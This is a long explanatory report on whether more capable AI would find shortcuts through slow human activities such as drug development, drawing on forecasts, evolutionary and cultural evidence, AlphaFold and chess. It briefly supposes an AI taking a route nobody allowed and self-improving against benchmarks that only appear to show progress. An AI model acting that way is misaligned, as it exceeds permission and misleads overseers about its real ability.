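# Would more general intelligence find shortcuts through complex human activity?

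## The claim and what it requires

Many forecasts about artificial intelligence (AI) assume that a sufficiently intelligent system would find easier ways to achieve what takes people years, such as developing a drug, building a company or establishing an industry. People spend much of that time testing, waiting, negotiating and correcting mistakes, and these forecasts assume the system would not have to do all of this. Other researchers think the work is slow for reasons that have little to do with intelligence: experiments take time to run, factories cost money, and people have to agree.

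A new medicine, for example, goes through several stages between idea and patient. Researchers first find a target, usually a protein that plays a part in a disease, and chemists design a molecule that acts on it. Laboratory and animal tests check basic safety, then trials in people establish whether the drug is safe and whether it works. A regulator decides whether to approve it. A manufacturer has to produce it in quantity and to a constant standard, doctors prescribe it, and patients use it. The US Food and Drug Administration's *The Drug Development Process* lists fewer stages but includes safety monitoring after the drug becomes available to the public. Biotility's *drug development overview*, from the University of Florida, notes that safety information can't be complete on the day of approval.

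Of these stages, finding a target and designing a molecule look the easiest for a far more intelligent system to skip. Much of that work is reasoning about what biologists already know, and a better reasoner might go straight to a good candidate. Laboratory and animal tests are harder to skip, because they show what a compound does inside a living thing, and biological processes take time. *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei's 2024 essay on what powerful AI could achieve, puts cell experiments at days or weeks, animal experiments at months and human ones often at years. Approval is a legal decision, so only a change in the law or in the regulator's practice removes it. Manufacture takes equipment and materials, though a clever designer might choose a molecule that existing factories can make. Even the last stage could be shortened, since a treatment that works in a single dose would spare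 doctors and patients years of repeat prescriptions.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel remarked to Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, that most human drug trials fail because the drug does not work. Amodei speculated that trials might take about a year once AI designs better drugs. Teslo objects in *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* that a lack of intelligence is rarely the most important barrier.

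### Terms

General intelligence here means the ability to learn, reason and plan across many kinds of task, including unfamiliar ones. Amodei uses the word in nearly the same sense, and acknowledges that some researchers see it as a collection of separate abilities rather than one. Intelligence is different from speed and from the number of copies running, though Amodei's imagined "country of geniuses in a datacenter" combines all three. Each system is smarter than a Nobel laureate in most fields, works at 10 to 100 times human speed, and runs in millions of copies. If a million copies try a million molecules and one of them works, the success may be due more to the number of attempts than to insight.

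Scaling means improving AI systems by adding computing power, data and training, without designing them for each task. Google DeepMind, by contrast, built AlphaFold for one job, predicting the shapes of proteins. Its success is therefore better evidence of what a well-chosen specialised tool can do than of what scaling can do.

A complex human activity is a process with many interdependent steps, people and physical conditions, much of which is unwritten. Examples include bringing a drug to patients, opening a mine and running a hospital.

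A bottleneck is the input or step that limits the whole, so improving the others adds little. Amodei gives the example of an air force that has run out of planes and would gain little by hiring more pilots. Slow steps limit speed in the same way. Suppose, with invented figures, that a medicine takes two years to find the target and design the molecule, and eight more for everything after. A system that did the first two years' work in an afternoon would get the medicine to patients in eight years instead of ten. Getting even better at design would save no more time unless the better molecule also shortened the later stages, as Amodei expects it would.

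A shortcut reaches the same result as the usual process but removes or replaces some of its steps. Doing the same steps faster does not count. Amodei argues, for example, that clinical trials are slow largely because most drugs barely work, so researchers need huge numbers of patients to tell a small benefit from chance. The number of patients needed falls roughly with the square of the effect, so a drug that works twice as well can show its benefit in about a quarter as many people. This makes the trial smaller and quicker but doesn't remove it, so it is not a shortcut. If regulators came to trust a computer simulation enough to drop the trial, that would be a shortcut. Whether a change counts also depends on how finely the steps are listed. Replacing animal tests with a simulation is a shortcut if animal testing is its own step, but only a faster version of the same step if "safety testing"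 is listed as a single step. For the medicine, this report uses the seven stages above as the fixed list.

The distinction matters because acceleration has a limit. Experiments that build on one another must be run in sequence, and Amodei accepts that a large project may therefore have a minimum duration that no increase in intelligence can lower. Faster thinking shortens the time between experiments, but a system could finish in less time than the experiments themselves take only by doing without some of them.

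A shortcut also has to reach the same result, so a method that satisfies the measure of success but misses the aim doesn't count. A drug can improve a blood test result without making patients healthier, and anyone who judged it by the test would think they had found a quick route to a cure. Economists and AI researchers call this problem Goodhart's law, which says that once people aim at a measure, it stops being a good guide to what they wanted. The problem comes up in Amodei's discussion of drugs against ageing, where the real outcome takes decades to observe. He guesses that the most important missing piece may be a reliable biological marker of ageing that a treatment could improve only by slowing ageing itself.

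The same worry applies to AI research. The forum post *Automating R&D is not sufficient for superintelligence* argues that an isolated AI that improved itself against benchmarks would only appear to approach superintelligence, meaning ability well beyond that of the best people in nearly every field. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) answers a similar objection with measures he thinks track general ability, such as how quickly a system masters a video game it has never seen.

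### A weak form and a strong form

The weak form of the claim is that some processes have shortcuts that more intelligence would find. The strong form is that most processes have such shortcuts and that scaling alone will be enough to find them.

A single clear case would establish the weak form. Successes alone could not establish the strong form, because it is a claim about proportions, and we would also need to know how often no shortcut was found. The strong form also combines the claim that most industries contain much easier routes with the claim that scaling will produce systems general enough to find them. Someone could accept the first claim but expect that finding those routes will take specialised systems, built field by field, or systems that learn for years on the job.

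Hardly anyone in this debate rejects the weak form. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) criticize the strong form in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, but they also ask what prevents drugs from being tested by computer simulation and whether regulators could work differently. Amodei, who is on the optimistic side, finds it equally implausible that superior intelligence would transform the world in seconds or days and that it would add very little. He expects a messy mixture that varies by field. People still disagree about how many processes have shortcuts, how large those shortcuts are and how soon anyone could use them.

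### Five requirements

For a shortcut to change what happens in the world, five things have to be true of it.

1. An easier route exists. It may not. The effect of a drug depends on a great many reactions that influence one another, and possibly nothing much simpler than a body will reveal it. Amodei gives the starker example of chaotic systems, such as three bodies in orbit around each other, where small errors grow so fast that even an enormous increase in computing power extends the forecast only slightly.

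2. Obtainable information is enough to find it. A combination lock opens in seconds for anyone who has the code, so an easy route certainly exists, but a clever burglar who lacks the code is hardly better off than a dull one. Amodei makes a similar point about particle physicists, who have plenty of ingenious theories and too little data to choose between them. There is a trap here for medicine in particular. If the only way to learn that a molecule is safe over five years is to give it to people for five years, then finding the shortcut requires the very step it was meant to remove.

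3. Scaled general ability extends to messy settings. A mathematical proof has a clear goal, and a checker can confirm it at once. A drug programme has goals that shift, records with gaps in them, colleagues with plans of their own, and feedback that arrives late or never. A system could be superb at the proof and mediocre at the programme.

4. The system can replace the other inputs or obtain them quickly. A perfect plan for a medicine still calls for chemicals, machines, volunteers and money. Either the plan gets by with less of them, or somebody supplies them soon. This requirement comes with a date attached, since a factory that is out of reach within two years may be routine within twenty. Amodei relies on that difference when he writes that intelligence at first runs into the other factors and later "increasingly routes around" them.

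5. People and institutions allow the route. Regulators have to accept the evidence, hospitals have to change their habits, and patients have to consent. An AI might, of course, take a route that nobody had allowed. Amodei assumes that a system with the right values would not want to break laws or harm people, and he treats the alternative as part of the separate subject of AI risk.

Amodei's essay gives its own list of limits on intelligence: the speed of the outside world, the need for data, intrinsic complexity, constraints from humans, and physical laws. Each fits somewhere among the five requirements. His list doesn't cover whether scaled ability extends to messy work, because his definition of powerful AI assumes that it does. He defines it as a system that can use every interface available to a person working at a computer and carries out tasks lasting days or weeks more skillfully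 than the most capable humans. That definition is reasonable for an essay about consequences, but it leaves open whether scaling will produce such a system. Erdil (2025), in *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, doubts that scaling will do so soon. He argues that real workplaces are full of details that people miss when they describe a research job as writing code and reasoning about results.

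All five requirements have to hold for the same route. If one route exists but nobody could discover it, and another is easy to discover but no regulator would permit it, neither is a usable shortcut. If each requirement had an 80% chance of holding, independently of the rest, a given route would meet all five about a third of the time (0.8 to the fifth power is 0.33). I would not treat that as an estimate for a whole process, because a capable system could discard routes that need a new factory or a new law and keep looking. The more routes a problem offers, the better the odds that at least one meets all five requirements.

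Read literally, the weak form is only about finding shortcuts, so it can be true even where nobody has the materials or permission to use them. A forecast about cures depends on all five requirements being met.

### Why forecasts depend on the answer

Anyone who predicts when AI will transform medicine or industry has to estimate both when AI will outdo human experts and how long the world outside the computer will take to change after that.

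Some forecasters now expect expert-level AI within a few years. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows development. They mean, roughly, that a company would choose AI researchers alone over a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, expects AI to at least match the best human experts in every field by 2030, because automated AI research would produce so much progress in a single year. Such a feedback loop, in which AI improves AI at an accelerating rate, is called an intelligence explosion. It suggests a narrower version of the shortcut claim, in which only AI research needs a shortcut and the resulting systems handle everything else.

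Researchers disagree about how likely such an explosion is. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a conversation hosted by Patel (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, one of Lifland's co-authors, gave more than a 50% chance that one would yield AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Ege Erdil, now a researcher at Google DeepMind, gave about 20%, and his median date for full automation is 2040. Erdil traces the difference to the single question of how far better AI researchers could get with a fixed pool of computing power and roughly fixed data. That question applies the requirement about other inputs to AI research itself.

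Forecasters who agree on those dates could still disagree about when new medicines will arrive. For example, two forecasters might both expect AI to surpass every biologist in 2030. One expects a wave of new drugs by 2032 because she believes AI will make most human testing unnecessary, while the other expects the same drugs in 2038 because he believes trials and approval will still take eight years. Amodei predicts that powerful AI would fit 50 to 100 years of biological progress into 5 to 10. He is very sceptical of a century's progress in one year because experiments and hardware need several rounds of revision, each with its own delay. He also expects the feedback loop of AI improving AI to matter less than people might imagine, because factors other than intelligence will eventually limit what AI achieves.

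The two sides do not divide neatly into believers and doubters about AI. Kapoor and colleagues, who think human and organisational change will set the pace, describe the strong view as the belief that superintelligence will transform society by "obliterating downstream bottlenecks". They attribute it to many heads of AI companies and some of the industry's fiercest critics. Their example is Amodei's compressed century, which is a little unfair because his essay spends pages on what intelligence cannot do. On the other side is Tamay Besiroglu, who founded the automation company Mechanize with Erdil. In a 2025 interview with Patel, *AGI is still 30 years away*, he denied that the world is "totally bottlenecked by not having enough good reasoning". He said growth also needs better supply chains, inventions in other industries and demand for the products, and he and Erdil support this argument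 with the history of the Industrial Revolution. Yet both men expect AI to raise economic growth to around 30% a year once it can stand in for human workers across the whole economy.

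## What human history says about intelligence as the constraint

Both sides also appeal to history from long before the Industrial Revolution. Humans and chimpanzees descend from a common ancestor that lived several million years ago, and their brains still share most of their anatomy. Yet humans have built cities and landed on the Moon, and chimpanzees probably never would, however long they had. People who expect a great deal from intelligence infer that a fairly small change in the brain can make a whole class of achievements possible. A system as far above humans as humans are above chimpanzees might then easily do things that take people a long time, such as developing drugs.

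### From apes to humans

The AI theorist Yudkowsky (2013) worked out this argument in detail in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*. He asks about the marginal returns to intelligence, meaning how much more a mind achieves when only its intelligence rises. If each improvement were ten times as hard to achieve as the one before, progress would soon stall. He argues that the fossil record shows no sign of this.

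Yudkowsky puts human brains at about four times the size of chimpanzee brains, while other researchers put them nearer three. He thinks most of the difference in ability comes from better algorithms, meaning better ways of processing information. Natural selection can change the size of an organ quickly, so enlargement alone would probably have taken much less time than human intelligence took to evolve. In any case, our ancestors did not need brains a hundred times larger, which counts against theories that each further step in intelligence requires exponentially more hardware.

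The brain also uses about a fifth of the body's energy. Suppose a mutation had let an early human do the same thinking on 19% of the body's energy instead of 20%. If further thinking had no longer been worth the energy, individuals with smaller brains would have done better, since they could have used the spare energy for their immune systems, for example. Brains grew instead, so extra thinking must have remained worth the energy it used. Economists see the same pattern when cheaper lighting leads people to spend more on light in total. But the benefit to early humans was more surviving offspring, which is a poor guide to what intelligence can achieve in science or industry. Yudkowsky himself points out that John von Neumann, the mathematician he uses as his example of extreme human intelligence, had one child.

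Yudkowsky also looks at how long each stage took. About 3.2 million years separate the early hominid *Australopithecus* from *Homo erectus*, and another 1.8 million separate *Homo erectus* from modern humans. If returns had fallen steeply, the later stage should have taken much longer than the earlier one. The comparison is rough, because nobody can measure how much cleverer each species was than the last. Selection for intelligence also probably grew stronger over time, which alone would have sped up the later stage, so he does not claim that returns rose.

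He argues against a steep fall using population genetics. A mutation that raises the number of surviving offspring by a fraction *s* has about a 2*s* chance of spreading through the population. If it does spread, it takes about 2 ln(*N*)/*s* generations in a population of *N*. With a 3% advantage and half a million individuals, the chance is 6% and the spread takes about 875 generations. If each new improvement to the brain had helped far less than the one before, nearly all of them would have died out by chance.

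This is decent evidence that greater intelligence kept bringing benefits up to the human level, but fossils can't show what happens above it. Yudkowsky sees no reason why the difficulty should rise sharply at that level, and he takes people's trouble multiplying three-digit numbers in their heads as a sign of how much room for improvement is left. That is reasonable as a point about minds, though better minds would still have to wait for slow experiments.

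The comparison with apes also treats intelligence as a single quantity. The evolutionary psychologist Tooby (2015), in *The Iron Law Of Intelligence*, called this a delusion. He argued that a program that makes a mind clever about one thing makes it stupid about others, so minds improve by collecting specialised programs. He concluded that adding more transistors would not produce general intelligence. That prediction now looks wrong, since companies train single models that write code, prove theorems and translate, and scaling accounts for much of their improvement. His doubt about the single scale is harder to dismiss. A system could be as far above people in mathematics as people are above chimpanzees, but have a much smaller lead over people in running a clinic.

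### Know-how that no one person invents

Anthropologists who study cultural evolution instead attribute the human lead to people learning from one another. They argue that each generation adds a little to what it inherits, until a group has tools and techniques that none of its members could have worked out alone. According to Harvard Magazine (2023), the anthropologist Joseph Henrich even believes that the need to acquire, store and organise cultural knowledge drove the threefold growth of the brain over the past two million years, which reverses the usual order of cause and effect.

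Stranded explorers are part of his evidence. Henrich and McElreath (2003), in *The Evolution of Cultural Evolution*, tell the story of Robert Burke, who set out in 1860 to cross Australia from south to north. Burke and three companions, Wills, King and Gray, left a base camp in the centre of the continent with twelve weeks of food, but the journey took longer than planned. Gray died on the way back, and the others reached the camp to find that their support crew had recently left. They tried to live off the land but failed to trap birds or rats. They never worked out how to catch fish either, although they were walking along a creek and local Aboriginal people kept giving them fish. They copied the local bread, made from a fern called nardoo, but didn't know how to remove its toxins. Burke and Wills died, poisoned and starving, on what had seemed to be enough food. King survived because an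 Aboriginal group, the Yantruwanta, took him in.

Burke's men were capable and had months of experience in the desert, yet they missed an easy way to get food that people living nearby knew. Henrich tells a similar story about the jungle of Darien, in Panama, where a well-supplied and cooperative party also failed at basic foraging. These cases show that intelligence can fail without know-how, but not how often it does, because explorers who coped don't give rise to such stories and Burke's men were exhausted by the time they had to learn. A cleverer party might have noticed what the cooks were doing.

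Good know-how can also look pointless to an intelligent person. *The human life history is adapted to exploit the adaptive advantages of culture* takes an example from Henrich: bitter manioc, a root that contains cyanide but becomes edible after thorough leaching and toasting. Someone who cut the process short might taste nothing wrong and still eat enough cyanide to cause serious harm over the years. Anyone looking for shortcuts risks dropping a step that seems useless but matters, and not seeing the damage until much later.

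An AI system starts from a better position than Burke did, because training on much of what people have written gives it a large part of accumulated human culture. It does not start with tacit knowledge, the know-how that people use but have not written down. If the cultural account is right, how well such a system does in a hospital or a chip factory depends a good deal on how much the work there relies on such knowledge.

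*Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* (Herrmann, Call and colleagues, 2007) tested the cultural account against the idea that humans simply have more general intelligence. The researchers gave the same 16 tasks to 105 German children aged two and a half, 106 chimpanzees in African sanctuaries and 32 orangutans in Indonesia. Some tasks were physical, such as keeping track of a hidden reward, judging which of two quantities was larger or reaching something with a stick. Others were social, such as learning a trick from a demonstration, following someone's gaze or working out what a person was trying to do. If humans simply had more general intelligence, the children should have done better than the apes on both kinds of task.

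Children and chimpanzees each got about 68% of the physical trials right, and orangutans got about 59%. On the social trials, the children scored about 74% and the two ape species scored between 33% and 36%. Within the physical tasks, the chimpanzees did better than the children at combining quantities and using the stick, while the children did better on tasks that required judging a cause before acting.

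So at two and a half, children differ from chimpanzees mostly in their skill at learning from and understanding other people. The experiment is weaker evidence about adults. The chimpanzees were ten years old on average, and abilities that appear later in childhood could separate the species even if culture contributed little to them. The experimenters were also human, which may have made the social tasks easier for the children.

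Yudkowsky took the cultural account seriously. He compares it to dividing an investment portfolio's return between shares and bonds. The more of humans' lead we attribute to language, writing and population size, the less we can attribute to the individual brain. If pooling knowledge was a threshold that humans have already crossed, a better brain might not bring another leap of the same size.

Building and using a culture also takes intelligence. Even if chimpanzees could transfer skills directly from brain to brain, they would probably never understand linear algebra. *The foundations of the human cultural niche* (Derex and Boyd, 2015) reports an experiment in which people and simple learning programs built virtual objects on a computer. Human reasoning played an important part in producing innovations, but groups made more complex objects than any isolated person could in the same time.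 *Experimental assessment of capacities for cumulative culture* (Caldwell, Atkinson and colleagues, 2019) describes another experiment, in which Dean and colleagues gave a puzzle box to groups of preschool children, chimpanzees and capuchin monkeys. Longer sequences of actions earned better rewards. The children generally reached the best rewards, with a good deal of teaching and imitation, while the chimpanzees and monkeys very rarely did. Dean's team reported no figures for children working alone, so it is hard to say how much working in a group helped them.

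Chimpanzees may have some cumulative culture. *Collective knowledge and the dynamics of culture in chimpanzees* reports the primatologist Christophe Boesch's argument that they developed techniques such as nut-cracking and honey extraction in stages, although researchers have had to infer those stages. The human advantage would then be one of degree, and intelligence is a plausible reason for it. Intelligence and culture each seem to be worth little without the other.

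AI systems may be able to pool knowledge better than humans. Yudkowsky suggests that humans could be barely past the threshold for doing so, since people pass on skills slowly, through talk and practice, while AI systems could copy a complete skill from one to another. But sharing everything with everyone may not be the best arrangement. Derex and Boyd's groups did best when they were large and only partly connected. *What Makes Us Smart* (Henrich and Muthukrishna, 2023) credits political, legal and scientific institutions with turning "mindless mobs into wise crowds". A million copies of one model would start with the same habits of thought, so they would need something like these institutions to keep them from all making the same mistake.

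### Differences between people

Comparisons between people avoid some of these difficulties, because everyone has the same kind of brain and most people in a country draw on a similar culture. Psychologists have long studied how well scores on general cognitive tests predict job performance. They measure this as a correlation, which is 0 when two things have no linear relation and 1 when they rise exactly in step. For years the standard estimate was 0.51, from Schmidt and Hunter's *The Validity and Utility of Selection Methods in Personnel Psychology* (1998). *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) cut it to 0.31. The square of the correlation is the share of variation in performance associated with the scores, so the revision lowered that share from about 26% to about 10%.

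The dispute over the new figure is mostly about one statistical correction. Employers tend to hire people who score well, so the people in a study differ less in ability than the applicants did, which lowers the measured correlation between scores and performance. Researchers raise the correlation to compensate. Sackett and colleagues argued that earlier analysts had raised it too far, because many studies tested existing employees who had not been selected using the test. Critics, including Oh, Le and Roth, replied that existing employees can also be a narrow group, and that the estimate is too low without the correction. With either figure, the scores help predict performance but leave most of the variation unexplained. Studies usually measure performance by a supervisor's rating, which adds some doubt.

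Long-term studies of very able children give stronger evidence that intelligence matters. *Life Paths and Accomplishments of Mathematically Precocious Males and Females Four Decades Later* (Lubinski, Benbow and Kell, 2014) followed up 1,650 people who had been in the top 1% for mathematical reasoning at 13. About 4% had tenure at a major research university, and the group as a whole had secured 681 patents, far more than would be expected of a random group. Earlier work from the same project found that the highest scorers within the top 1% went on to earn more doctorates and patents than the lowest, so there was no sign of a level above which more ability stops mattering.

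This evidence is not a safe guide to the effects of intelligence beyond the human range. A correlation depends on how much the people in the sample differ. Height is a weak predictor of points scored among professional basketball players, even though it clearly matters in basketball. Most jobs are also designed for people of ordinary ability. A cashier twice as clever as the others can't sell twice as much, but a much more capable system might remove the need for a till, which no correlation among cashiers would reveal.

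Careers may instead make intelligence look more productive than it is, because clever people compete for a limited number of professorships and senior posts. Each of them can gain by being cleverer than the rest without society gaining as much.

### A million von Neumanns

A thought experiment about John von Neumann is one attempt to get around this problem by considering the whole economy. Von Neumann did important work in quantum mechanics, game theory and computer design, and many colleagues thought him the cleverest person they had met. Patel asked Erdil and Besiroglu how adding a million von Neumanns to the world would affect growth, compared with adding a million people of average ability. Erdil agreed that the von Neumanns would have a "much greater" effect.

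That was a concession, given his and Besiroglu's doubts about reasoning as the main limit on growth, but its size depends on the comparison. A million average people would add about 0.01% to the world's population and presumably about as much to its output, so an effect a hundred times as large would still be only about 1%. But everyone can use a discovery, unlike a day's work. Most computers still follow a basic design that von Neumann helped set out, and a few more ideas of that kind could raise output for decades.

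A million is also a lot compared with the number of people who do research. UNESCO's 2021 science report counted nearly nine million full-time researchers worldwide, so the newcomers would add more than a tenth to the headcount and much more to the talent. Extra people of ordinary ability might be no substitute for them. Yudkowsky cites the chess match in which Garry Kasparov beat "The World", a large crowd that voted on each move over the internet.

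The gains would vary widely by field. In pure mathematics, a von Neumann needs little beyond time and colleagues, and results might come within months. In drug development, the newcomers would at first have to share the existing laboratories, animals and trial patients with everyone already there. Some would go into engineering, management or government to work on those shortages, but that would take years. The real von Neumann also waited years for a computer. His team at Princeton began work on it in 1946, but his engineers struggled with its memory, and it did not come into full use until the early 1950s.

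Yudkowsky also sketches a pessimistic version, though he does not believe it, in which the work von Neumanns do grows only with the logarithm of their number. Each tenfold increase in their number would then add the same amount of work, so going from one to a million would add only six times as much as going from one to ten. The new von Neumanns would also arrive after earlier scientists had made the easy discoveries.

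The philosopher Thorstad, in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, gives figures that point in this direction. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, produced over forty US-approved drugs. By the 2000s, it produced less than one. Research on computer chips became about eighteen times less productive between 1971 and 2014. These figures are a good reason not to expect output to rise in proportion to the number of geniuses. They don't show that the extra output would be small, because chips kept improving throughout that period as companies put in more people and money. And if part of the decline in drugs comes from stricter rules and costlier trials, a shortage of ideas isn't the only cause.

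All these von Neumanns are still within the human range. Patel argued that natural selection has not worked for long on whatever set von Neumann apart, so AI developers might push it much further. Erdil did not object to trying, and added that there is nothing special about the human level. Besiroglu accepted that superhuman systems would come, but he expected a country of geniuses in a datacenter to run into limits until the rest of the economy had built up the capital to use their ideas. How tight those limits are depends on how easily one input can replace another, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution.

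### The "horsepower explosion"

In the same conversation, Besiroglu said that calling the effect of AI an "intelligence explosion" is like calling the Industrial Revolution a "horsepower explosion". Physical power increased enormously, but agriculture, transport, law and finance also changed, and cities grew. He thinks a description that singles out horsepower misses most of what happened, and he expects very capable AI to be one part of a similarly broad change.

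The comparison supports him only if those other changes were not simply results of steam power, and several clearly were not. English farms became more productive well before steam played any role in farming. Patents rested on a law of 1624, and the Bank of England dates from 1694. Turnpike roads and canals carried goods long before railways, and Richard Arkwright's cotton mill at Cromford, which opened in 1771, ran on water power. As late as 1800, water supplied British industry with roughly three times as much power as steam.

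The steam engine itself depended on earlier changes. Thomas Newcomen's engine of 1712 used so much fuel that it was profitable mainly at coal mines, where coal was cheap and flooding was a constant problem. James Watt patented a far more efficient design in 1769, but it needed an accurately bored cylinder. John Wilkinson made one using a machine he had developed for boring cannon. Watt also needed money from his partner, Matthew Boulton, and in 1775 an act of Parliament extended his patent.

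Other changes do trace back to steam. It drained deeper mines, drove ships against the wind and made long-distance railways practical. Cities grew partly because steam let factory owners build in towns instead of beside fast rivers. Railways needed so much capital that they changed how people invested. Someone in 1760 who listed the shortages that would hold back steam would have been right about most of them, but might not have guessed that steam would help remove one of them, the shortage of transport.

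Crafts (2004), in *Steam as a General Purpose Technology*, estimated that steam contributed little to British growth before 1830 and had its greatest effect about a century after Watt's invention. That fits Besiroglu's view well, but it also fits a possibility less comfortable for him, that a powerful input can look minor for decades and then transform the economy.

The comparison is weakest where it treats intelligence as a physical input like horsepower. People had to think, which an engine could not do, to draft a patent law, survey a canal or see that a cannon-boring machine would make a good cylinder. Intelligence therefore went into every item on Besiroglu's list, and a better thinker might have found several of them sooner.

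But Besiroglu's side can reasonably reply that people in 1800 were probably not much cleverer than people in 1500, even if the economic historian Gregory Clark is right that natural selection helped a little. Growth accelerated anyway, so something other than individual intelligence must have changed. Yudkowsky attributes this kind of progress to time, because many discoveries have to come one after another. Nobody could have invented the jet plane at the same time as the internal combustion engine. He expects computers to go through such sequences much faster than people, because they can carry out enormous numbers of steps in order.

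That seems right for the steps that consist of thinking. But many steps in the history of steam power consisted of casting iron, raising money and getting permission. Parliament rejected the first bill for the Liverpool and Manchester Railway in 1825 and passed a second in 1826, and the line opened in 1830.

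## Whether an easier route exists

The clearest case so far of AI opening an easier route comes from biology. A protein is a chain of small molecules called amino acids. The chain folds into a shape that largely determines what the protein does. Drug designers want to know this shape because many drugs work by fitting into a pocket on a protein's surface. Until recently, the only dependable way to find it was through laboratory experiments.

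### The shapes of proteins

To find a protein's structure, researchers first have to make the protein in quantity and purify it. In the traditional method, they get it to form crystals, fire X-rays at them and use the way the rays scatter to work out where the atoms are. In a newer method, which doesn't require crystals, they freeze the protein and image it with an electron microscope. Tunyasuvunakool, Adler and colleagues (2021) point out in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction for the human proteome* that the work can fail at any stage, for example because the protein is too large or changes shape too easily. One structure could take months or years. By 2021 laboratories had worked out the structures of about 100,000 different proteins, while biologists knew the amino-acid sequences of billions.

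AlphaFold predicts a protein's shape from its sequence, often within minutes. Jumper, Evans and colleagues (2021) describe the system in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold*. They entered it in the 2020 round of CASP, a blind test held every two years. The organisers hand out the sequences of proteins whose structures laboratories have only just solved or are still solving. Entrants then have three weeks to send in predictions, according to *Protein structure prediction by AlphaFold2*. AlphaFold's median error for the protein's backbone, excluding the worst-placed 5% of each chain, was 0.96 ångströms, against 2.8 for the next best entry. AlphaFold's error was smaller than the width of a carbon atom, which is about 1.4 ångströms. *Assessment of prediction methods for protein structures determined by NMR in CASP14* puts the error at about 1.5 ångströms by a different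 measure.

AlphaFold predicts a protein's shape without simulating how it folds. Physicists had tried to calculate shapes from the forces between atoms, but the calculation is too large for most proteins. An easier route happens to exist because of how proteins evolve. When two amino acids touch in the folded protein, a change in one often goes with a change in the other, so biologists can compare versions of a protein from many species and infer which parts touch. *Starting at Go* dates the turn towards statistical methods like this to around 2010. AlphaFold combines this evidence with patterns it learned from known structures.

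Before this success, the writer Ramez Naam had used computational chemistry, including some kinds of protein folding, as an example of problems that become disproportionately harder as they grow. He took this as a reason to doubt that AI could rapidly make itself more intelligent. *Complexity no Bar to AI*, an essay by the independent researcher Gwern Branwen, replies that proofs of difficulty usually concern exact answers to the worst cases, which people rarely need. A problem that is intractable in general can therefore still be easy in the cases that matter. Proteins in living things, for example, are far from the worst cases, because natural selection has removed most chains that fold unreliably.

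AlphaFold can spare researchers much of the laboratory work on new proteins because it learned from the slow laboratory work of earlier researchers. It trained mainly on the Protein Data Bank, where laboratories have deposited protein structures since 1971. In 1975, an equally capable program would have had only a handful of structures and very few sequences to learn from. The easy route may have existed then, but nobody had the information needed to find it.

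AlphaFold is a shortcut for someone who needs to find a protein's shape, because it removes the need to purify and crystallise the protein. For someone developing a medicine, it speeds up the first two of the seven stages but removes none. Its coverage is also incomplete. Tunyasuvunakool and colleagues found that it made confident predictions for 58% of the amino acids in human proteins, compared with the 17% covered by experiments. Much of the remainder probably has no fixed shape, so even a more intelligent system could not find a single correct structure for it. The researchers cite an estimate that between 37% and 50% of the amino acids in human proteins lie in such disordered regions. *Hallucinations in AlphaFold3 for Intrinsically Disordered Proteins* (2025) describes errors that a later version of AlphaFold makes on proteins with these regions.

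*The Role of AI in Facilitating Interdisciplinary Collaboration* (2025) concludes that AlphaFold assists structural biologists without replacing them, and that they still have to check and refine its predictions by experiment. *Quo Vadis?* (2026), a review of AI in science, gives an example from malaria research. Researchers determined the structure of Pfs48/45, a protein the parasite needs to develop inside the mosquito, by combining AlphaFold's prediction with laboratory work. Proteins also move, which a single predicted shape doesn't capture. *Inverse problems with experiment-guided AlphaFold* (2025) presents a way to steer AlphaFold 3 with laboratory measurements to model the range of shapes a protein takes.

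A drug company could not learn from even a perfect structure whether acting on the protein helps patients. Tunyasuvunakool and colleagues used their structure predictions to study DGAT2, an enzyme that helps the body make fat. They found a pocket in the enzyme and fitted a known inhibitor into it on the computer, which gave them a plausible account of how the inhibitor works. They said experiments would have to confirm it. Earlier work had shown that blocking DGAT2 improved liver function in mice with liver disease, which no one could have learned from the enzyme's shape.

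### How much room is left

Headroom is the gap between the best performance so far and the best possible. Noughts and crosses has none, because two careful players always draw. A child can learn to play perfectly, and a system a million times more intelligent would still draw against that child.

Some serious problems have almost as little room for improvement. In the travelling salesman problem, the task is to find the shortest tour through a set of places, and the number of possible tours grows very rapidly as places are added. Gwern mentions a tour of 1,904,711 places around the world, known since 2007, that is within 0.0474% of the shortest possible length, so no new method could shorten it by more than about one part in two thousand. Real delivery companies' routes are further from optimal. Gwern notes that saving the last 1% or 2% could be worth a lot in a business with thin profit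 margins, but the parcels would still arrive at about the same time.

Chess can be played far better than humans play it, but programs improved slowly beyond the human level. Edward Felten, a Princeton computer scientist, argued in a 2018 post for Princeton CITP, the university's technology policy centre, that playing strength rose only with the logarithm of the inputs. Over more than 30 years, computing power grew exponentially and chess algorithms improved at a similar pace, but strength on the standard Elo scale rose in almost a straight line.

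Felten asked what would happen if designing better machines were like this too. If intelligence *I* improves at a rate proportional to log *I*, then after time *T* it will have grown roughly as *T* log *T*, which is only slightly faster than linear growth and nothing like an explosion. He thought it very plausible that machine design works this way, but he did not claim to know.

One reply is that Elo points already measure strength logarithmically, because every 400 points multiply the expected odds by ten. A player who is 100 points ahead should score about 64%, one 400 ahead about 91%, and one 800 ahead about 99%. Linear growth in Elo therefore means exponential growth in the odds of winning. Gwern compares Magnus Carlsen at his peak, rated 2882, with the program Komodo at 3358. Komodo should score about 94% in a single game and, ignoring draws, win about 99.8% of five-game matches. Small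 advantages add up in contests with many moves and in work where success depends on many factors at once. If seven factors multiply and each improves by 10%, the result nearly doubles.

So the returns in chess look small or enormous depending on what one counts. Felten would be right to answer that a drug developer has no opponent to outplay. A slightly better drug does not take the whole prize, as a slightly better move can in chess, and most patients care how much a drug improves their health, however it ranks against others.

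Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, estimate that effective computing power for AI has been growing about tenfold a year, counting better chips, more spending and more efficient algorithms. Even with logarithmic returns, that growth would add a steady amount of ability each year for as long as it lasted. This counters the expectation that progress will stop, but it doesn't refute Felten's case against an explosion.

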